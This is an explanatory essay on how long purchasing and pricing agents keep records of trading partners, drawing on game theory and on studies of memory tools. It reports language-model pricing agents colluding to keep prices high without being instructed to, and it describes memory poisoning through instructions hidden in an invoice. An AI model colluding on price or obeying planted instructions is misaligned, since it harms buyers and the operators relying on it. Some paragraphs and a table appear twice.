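This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $12 counts as cooperation. If both suppliers play tit-for-tat, one that switches permanently to $11 earns $300 in the first week and $150 a week afterwards. Keeping the price at $12 is better for a supplier if the chance δ of another week is above 2/3. At that price, the factory pays $100 a week more than it would if the suppliers competed. Forgiveness repairs misunderstandings between a buyer and a supplier, but here it would protect the high price from accidental price wars.

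Pricing programs can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which firms set prices with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate, and each saw only the prices from the previous round. With 15 prices to choose from, each program in a two-firm market had 225 situations to learn about.

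After training, the programs charged prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 per cent is competitive profit and 100 per cent is monopoly profit, they typically earned between 70 and 90 per cent. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds. This pattern of punishment followed by forgiveness needed only one round of memory. Collusion weakened but did not disappear with three or four firms.

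These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Half a million rounds would take more than 1,300 years with one price change a day, or about a year with one a minute. The programs also trained against each other in a stable simulated market, which makes coordination easier than it would be among different programs with changing costs.

Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices, sales and profits and could leave themselves notes for later rounds. The researchers used two prompts, neither of which included an instruction to collude. Both called for high long-run profits, and one added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, but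 were higher when the prompt didn't mention undercutting. In their written plans, the agents often said they wanted to avoid price wars.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied language-model sellers in simulated markets where buyers and sellers both post offers. Sellers were more likely to collude when they could message each other, and the tendency to collude differed between models. An operator can therefore prevent some collusion by not letting its agent message competitors, but the GPT-4 agents kept prices high even though they could not message each other.

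### Whether a shorter memory would prevent collusion

Cutting a pricing agent's memory from a year to a week would do little to stop sellers from keeping prices high, since tit-for-tat and the programs that Calvano and colleagues trained need to remember only one round. Shorter records might even make it easier for two sellers to sustain a high price. Many of the models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated less as their records grew, though that experiment did not simulate a market.

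Removing the memory completely would, in theory, rule out punishment, but high prices don't always depend on punishment. Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008) found that such programs could learn to restrict output, which raises prices, even when they had no way to punish each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result. If one seller uses any of a broad class of standard learning algorithms and a second seller then chooses its best response, prices can approach the monopoly level even if the second seller ignores the first seller's past prices.

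Prices also remain public after a log is deleted. An agent with no stored history can look up what its competitor charges today and match it, so it still has the information required for tit-for-tat. Notes like those the GPT-4 agents kept can also remain after the deletion.

Buyers may do better to control what sellers can find out. In the factory example, suppose one supplier secretly cuts its price to $11, and after the other detects this d weeks later, both charge $11 permanently. The cut earns the first supplier an extra $100 a week until detection and loses it $50 a week afterwards, so it is profitable if δ to the power d is below 2/3. With δ at 0.95, the suppliers can sustain the high price if they detect cuts within seven weeks, but not if detection takes eight. The factory can slow detection by having its purchasing agent collect sealed quotes and never reveal the winning or losing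 price. A supplier whose orders suddenly stop can still guess why. Splitting orders unpredictably between suppliers would make that guess less reliable, but the factory would sometimes pay the higher price.

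## Choosing a retention rule for deployed agents

An operator can apply only the retention rules that its software supports. Agents sold in 2025 and 2026 keep information in four main ways: text left in the prompt, automatic summaries, searchable stores, and files that the agent edits itself. Developers built these mainly to help an agent finish long tasks or remember its user, but their default settings also determine what the agent remembers about trading partners.

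According to Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*, the default topics include anything the user asks the agent to remember or forget. If a supplier's messages reach the agent in the user's role, the supplier might be able to make the agent forget a bad delivery by asking it to. Entries never expire unless the developer sets a time limit, and a default limit restarts with every update. With a default limit of 90 days, a complaint that the model updates every month would never expire.

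Agents can also keep notes in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of up to 2,000 files that the agent can rewrite unless the developer makes them read-only. The tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* keeps the files on the developer's own systems. That guide suggests periodically deleting files that haven't been opened for a long time, which would erase the record of a supplier that stays away long enough. According to Anthropic, its programming agent, Claude Code, starts each session afresh and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes, so an entry's position in a file can matter too.

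| Storage | Likely loss or distortion | Who can delete it | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Oldest events, or evidence without the comments on it | Developer, or software automatically | Plain text carries over |
| Automatic summary | Dates, counts and circumstances | Developer, or the next summary | Readable summaries carry over, encrypted ones may not |
| Searchable store | Facts outside the chosen topics, or entries the search misses | Developer, the managing model, or an expiry setting | Text carries over, but changing the search model may require a new store |
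| Files the agent edits | Whatever the agent omits or rewrites | Developer, and the agent if it has write access | Text carries over |

The same records may affect an agent's behaviour differently after a change of model. In Affonso's results, for example, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, so an operator that changes models has to test the agent again on the same records.

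### Four ways of storing a partner's conduct

The simplest method is to leave the conversation in the prompt. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 6)* (Tzolov, 2026) explains that the chat memory in Spring AI, a framework for building agents, drops the oldest messages when its window fills up. The window holds a fixed number of messages, not weeks, so a supplier could push a record of a bad delivery out of it by sending many messages. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective method, which clears old tool results. An inspection report may well arrive as a tool result, and clearing it would delete the evidence but leave the agent's comments about the supplier.

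With automatic summaries, a model condenses the older part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says that developers can keep the most recent turns word for word. The default instruction in an earlier guide, Anthropic's *Compaction*, covers whatever would help the model continue its task, such as "the state, next steps, learnings". It doesn't mention dates, counts of good deliveries or the partner's explanation, though a developer can replace it with an instruction that does. OpenAI encrypts its summaries and says they aren't meant for people to read, so an operator can't check what they contain about a partner. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, calls the output of these built-in tools "provider-specific", which suggests that it won't carry over to another company's model.

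Google Cloud's Memory Bank is a searchable store. A language model extracts facts from conversations and decides whether to add, update or delete entries, and the agent later retrieves the relevant ones. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*, the default topics include anything the user asks the agent to remember or forget. If a supplier's messages reach the agent in the user's role, the supplier might be able to make it forget a bad delivery by asking. Entries never expire unless the developer sets a time limit, and a default limit restarts with every update. With a 90-day default limit, a complaint that the model revises every month would never expire.

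Agents can also keep notes in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of up to 2,000 files that the agent can rewrite unless the developer makes them read-only. The tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* keeps the files on the developer's own systems. That guide suggests periodically deleting files that haven't been opened for a long time, which would erase the record of a supplier that stays away long enough. An entry's position in a file can also matter, because Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, starts each session afresh and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

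| Storage | Likely loss or distortion | Who can delete it | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Oldest events, or evidence without the comments on it | Developer, or software automatically | Plain text carries over |
| Automatic summary | Dates, counts and circumstances | Developer, or the next summary | Readable summaries carry over, encrypted ones may not |
| Searchable store | Facts outside the chosen topics, or entries the search misses | Developer, the managing model, or an expiry setting | Text carries over, but changing the search model may require a new store |
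| Files the agent edits | Whatever the agent omits or rewrites | Developer, and the agent if it has write access | Text carries over |

Models can respond very differently to the same records, so an operator that moves an agent and its records to a new model has to test the agent again on those records.

### What adding, deleting and summarising do

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how adding and deleting memory entries affects an agent's work. Their agents stored past tasks with the answers they had given and retrieved similar ones as examples for new tasks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. One agent answered questions about hospital records and another identified attacks on computer networks. The researchers chose which entries to keep using either a language model's judgment or a comparison with the correct answers.

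| What the agent kept | Hospital records: accuracy | Entries | Network attacks: accuracy | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of examples | 16.9% | 100 | 60.3% | 100 |
| Everything | 13.0% | 2,411 | 60.0% | 1,300 |
| Answers a language model approved | 31.4% | 1,881 | 60.7% | 1,083 |
| The same, minus entries it found unhelpful | 32.0% | 1,818 | 53.1% | 1,115 |
| Correct answers only | 38.9% | 1,012 | 63.3% | 860 |
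| The same, minus entries that led to errors | 42.7% | 784 | 67.7% | 755 |
| The same, minus seldom-used entries as well | 42.9% | 248 | 63.5% | 82 |

Keeping everything did no better than keeping a fixed set, because the agents copied their own earlier mistakes. Deleting entries helped when the judge was reliable but could do harm when it was not, as in the network task. A buyer can usually judge the grade of a shipment by inspecting it. It is much harder to tell whether a late shipment was deliberate, and a language model's guess about intent is a poor reason to delete or keep an entry.

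The experiment measured skill at a task, and seldom-used entries were expendable in the hospital task. In a record of a partner, a seldom-used entry can still be important. Evidence that a supplier committed serious fraud may matter only once in two years, when that supplier bids for a large contract.

Repeated summarising can also make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could solve without memory. They had the model write lessons from the correct solutions and revise those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

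Newer models declined too. An agent running GPT-5.5, with full control of its own notes, scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and fell to 68 after 400 steps. One running Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 per cent without notes to 58, then fell to 48. In a related test, agents that could choose between raw examples and lessons mostly kept the raw examples, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

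Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage partly to lessons that omit the conditions under which they apply, and partly to mixing unrelated tasks. A buyer's agent might make the same mistakes by shortening "late twice during the port strike" to "often late", or by summarising several suppliers together. Nobody appears to have measured this for records of partners. The puzzles were a favourable case, though, because every solution was correct, whereas a supplier's messages may be misleading.

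### Six retention rules

The six rules below work with any readable storage. Let d be 1 if the partner defected this week and 0 otherwise. Each rule comes with the test that the purchasing agent, A, applies in the example that follows.

- Fixed window: keep the last n weeks. Here n is 20, and the partner fails the test with two or more defections on record.
- Fading weights: keep a single score, S. Each week, replace S with λS + d, where λ = 2^(−1/h) and h is the half-life. With a half-life of ten weeks, λ is 0.933. A defection adds 1 at first, and its contribution falls to 0.5 after ten weeks and 0.25 after twenty. The partner fails when S is 1.25 or more.
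- Running counts: keep the total number of defections, D, and of weeks, N. The partner fails when D is at least 2 and D/N is at least 5 per cent.
- Written summary: after each week, a language model rewrites its note on the partner using the old note and the latest events. The partner fails when the model decides not to trust it.
- Longer retention of serious breaches: treat ordinary defections as in the fixed window, but keep a serious one, such as a forged safety certificate, for 104 weeks. One serious breach is enough to fail.
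- Expiry after good conduct: delete all bad entries after g good deliveries in a row. Here g is 10, and the partner fails with two entries on file.

Designers already use recency to decide which memories an agent retrieves. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes a well-known system, Generative Agents, that scores memories by how recent, important and relevant they are. A fading score for a partner takes less storage than a window of recent interactions, because the agent can update the score after each interaction and discard the history.

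### One buyer and five suppliers

Suppose A trades weekly with five suppliers for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A cooperates with any supplier that passes the test. If a supplier fails, A buys only a small trial lot that week. Each side then earns 1 point, and A still learns whether the lot was good. The trial lot is a precaution rather than a punishment, so an honest supplier that fails the test has nothing to retaliate against.

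- The honest supplier ships the wrong grade by accident in 1 per cent of weeks.
- The occasional cheat defects in every tenth week, including on trial lots.
- The extortioner uses the zero-determinant strategy with a factor of 3.
- The waiting cheat knows A's rule and cheats as often as it can without failing the test.
- The reformed supplier cheated every other week for 40 weeks and has delivered properly since.

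The columns on the honest supplier measure cooperation and recovery after error. The columns on the two cheats show the supplier's average points a week, as a measure of resistance to exploitation. The supplier would earn 3 a week by being consistently honest. The table leaves out the extortioner, which fails under every numerical rule, and the written summary, which has no fixed outcome.

| Rule | Honest: weeks on trial lots | Honest: trial lots after two accidents five weeks apart | Occasional cheat: points | Waiting cheat: points | Reformed: trial lots before A trusts it |
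|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 1.7% | 15 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 18 |
| Fading weights | Under 1% | 5 | 1.80 | 3.08 | 26 |
| Running counts | Almost none after two years | 0, once N is above 40 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 361 |
| Serious breaches kept longer | 1.7% | 15 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 18 |
| Expiry after good conduct | 1.0% | 10 | 1.00 | 3.18 | 10 |

Under all five rules, A forgives a single ordinary accident. The rules differ most over the reformed supplier, which needs 10 good trial lots under the good-conduct rule but almost seven years of them under running counts. Running counts also change slowly when a supplier turns bad, so after 400 clean weeks it could cheat 22 times in a row before A reacted.

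Fading weights penalize an honest supplier only lightly for two accidents close together, but they let a supplier that cheats occasionally return to normal trade for three weeks in every ten. Keeping records of serious breaches longer doesn't change the results in the table because all the defections in it are ordinary. But if A mistakes an accident for fraud, the honest supplier spends two years on trial lots.

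Caution also lowers A's score. If A tolerated occasional cheating, it would earn 2.7 points a week instead of 1. Strictness benefits A only if it persuades the cheat to stop, deters others or leads A to a better supplier.

The extortioner defects in 36 per cent of weeks against a buyer that always cooperates, so it fails the test within about six weeks on average. It treats A's trial lots as defections and never cooperates after mutual defection, so it soon fails every trial. Both sides then earn 1 point a week, whereas A would earn 1.91 by submitting, and a retention rule can't remove that dilemma.

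The waiting cheat earns at most 0.18 points a week more than it would by staying honest. Under the fixed window, A can remove this gain by switching to a trial lot at random in 5 per cent of the weeks when one defection is on file. Each side would then lose about 2 points per honest accident.

With a written summary, the result depends on the model and on how the summary is worded. A note such as "has had quality problems" has no date, so it can't expire automatically, and it fits the honest supplier after two accidents as well as the occasional cheat. Monoli and colleagues' experiment suggested that an agent's own conclusions may keep influencing it after the evidence is gone. The reformed supplier would then depend on the model to notice the change and rewrite its note.

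### Keeping evidence without acting on all of it

The good-conduct rule is the quickest to trust a reformed supplier, but it is also the most profitable for a cheat who waits to be trusted before cheating again. With only a short record, an agent can't tell the two apart until the cheat defects again.

A can tell the waiting cheat from the reformed supplier if it also keeps an archive, a full log that plays no part in the weekly decision. A's program can use the archive to count relapses, which are defections by a supplier whose bad entries A had already deleted from its working record. Suppose a supplier fails if it relapses four times in 80 weeks, the threshold used earlier to separate careful partners from cheats. The waiting cheat can then relapse only three times in 80 weeks without failing, which lowers its average from 3.18 to 3.075 points. The reformed supplier never relapses, so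 it still needs only 10 good trial lots.

The separation works only if the model that places the orders can't read the archive. The model should receive the last few deliveries and the result of the test, and the program should do the counting. An agent that can search five years of logs may find an old fraud and act on it, regardless of the retention rule for the working record.

Some commercial memory stores already have part of this structure. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes how Memory Bank keeps unchangeable past versions of each entry alongside its current text. Anthropic offers a process that condenses a store into a new one and leaves the original unchanged. In both cases, the agent works from the newer text while the older text remains available for checking.

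### False entries, correction and the law

False records are worse than no records. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that extract memories from long conversations and found that they invent, distort and omit facts, and that these errors carry through to later answers. In one example, a user describes getting over a dislike of parrots, and the system records that the user dislikes parrots. An agent could make the same mistake about a supplier that has reformed. Agents may also assume their memories are correct without checking them, according to *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025).

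Partners can also plant false entries. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions in a document could make an agent write malicious text into its store, which later sessions would trust. A supplier might hide such an instruction in an invoice. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* calls this memory poisoning and suggests screening prompts and simulating attacks. A more direct protection is to let the inspection system write the delivery log and give the agent read-only access to it.

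Letting a partner see and challenge its record would catch some of the remaining errors. Correcting false reports makes A less likely to condemn a careful partner, and it can stop two agents from repeatedly retaliating because their records disagree. But a cheat would dispute its true entries too, so A needs evidence that a third party can check, such as photographs or a signed inspection report. A can show a partner its entries without revealing when they expire, which makes it harder for the partner to time its next offence.

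In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see the data that an organisation holds on them and to have errors corrected. It also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The regulation does not protect companies as such, but it covers sole traders and employees named in a supplier's messages. An operator can hold less personal data by storing the grade and date of each delivery and leaving out who said what. The archive still needs its own end date, such as the expiry of the period for bringing legal claims.

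Deletion can also destroy the evidence needed to investigate an incident. Memory Bank keeps past versions for 365 days by default, but once someone deletes an entry, its history remains accessible for only 48 hours. If an agent deletes its note on a disputed order on a Friday evening, the history may be gone by Monday. Anthropic's stores keep past versions for at least 30 days, even after deletion, and developers can export them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says developers can also trace an entry to the agent and session that wrote it.

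An operator that might discover a problem months later needs to copy the history to a place the agent can't change. The EU's AI Act provides for at least six months of automatic logs from systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness but not those that do ordinary purchasing. If such a log contains personal data that the operator must erase, Anthropic's redaction feature can remove the text of an old version and keep the record of who changed it and when.

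### The case for long records and the case for short ones

The strongest reason to keep everything is that an operator can always limit how much history its agent acts on but can't recover what it has deleted. A partner that cheats occasionally looks like a careful one for many months, and extortion is visible only in the order of both sides' moves. An operator that discovers a flaw in its retention rule can test a better one on old histories only if it kept them.

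Long memories also deter larger frauds when both sides expect to trade for a long time. A supplier loses 2 points for each week it spends on trial lots. If the dealings will last another 100 weeks on average, it can expect to lose about 36 points from 20 weeks of trial lots and about 128 from 104 weeks.

Past experience can also make an agent better at its work. *MEMO* combined a lasting bank of lessons with a search for better prompts, and GPT-4o mini's average win rate in five text games rose from 25.1 to 49.5 per cent. This result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lessons.

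One argument for short records is that partners change. A supplier may have new managers, or its agent may run on a different model from the one that cheated last year, so old entries may not describe the current partner. False entries last as long as the record does. A partner that can never clear its name has less reason to behave well. In a relationship that lasts ten weeks on average, extending the trial lots from 20 weeks to 104 raises the expected penalty for fraud only from about 16 points to 18. Liu and colleagues found that longer visible histories often made language models cooperate less. Stored data can also leak, and a five-year archive would expose more of the partner's business than a ten-week one.

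Keeping an archive alongside a short working record addresses most of the concerns on both sides, but only if partners believe that the operator won't consult the older entries. An operator that still has those entries can always read them, and has a reason to when a large order is at stake. For much the same reason, the lenders in Elul and Gottardi's model would not voluntarily forget old defaults. Permanent deletion makes forgiveness believable but gives up the evidence. The operator can instead place the archive with an outside auditor that reports only the number of relapses unless there is an incident, and then releases the rest. An auditor may be worth paying for on a large contract, but for small weekly orders, deletion is cheaper and easier for a partner to trust.
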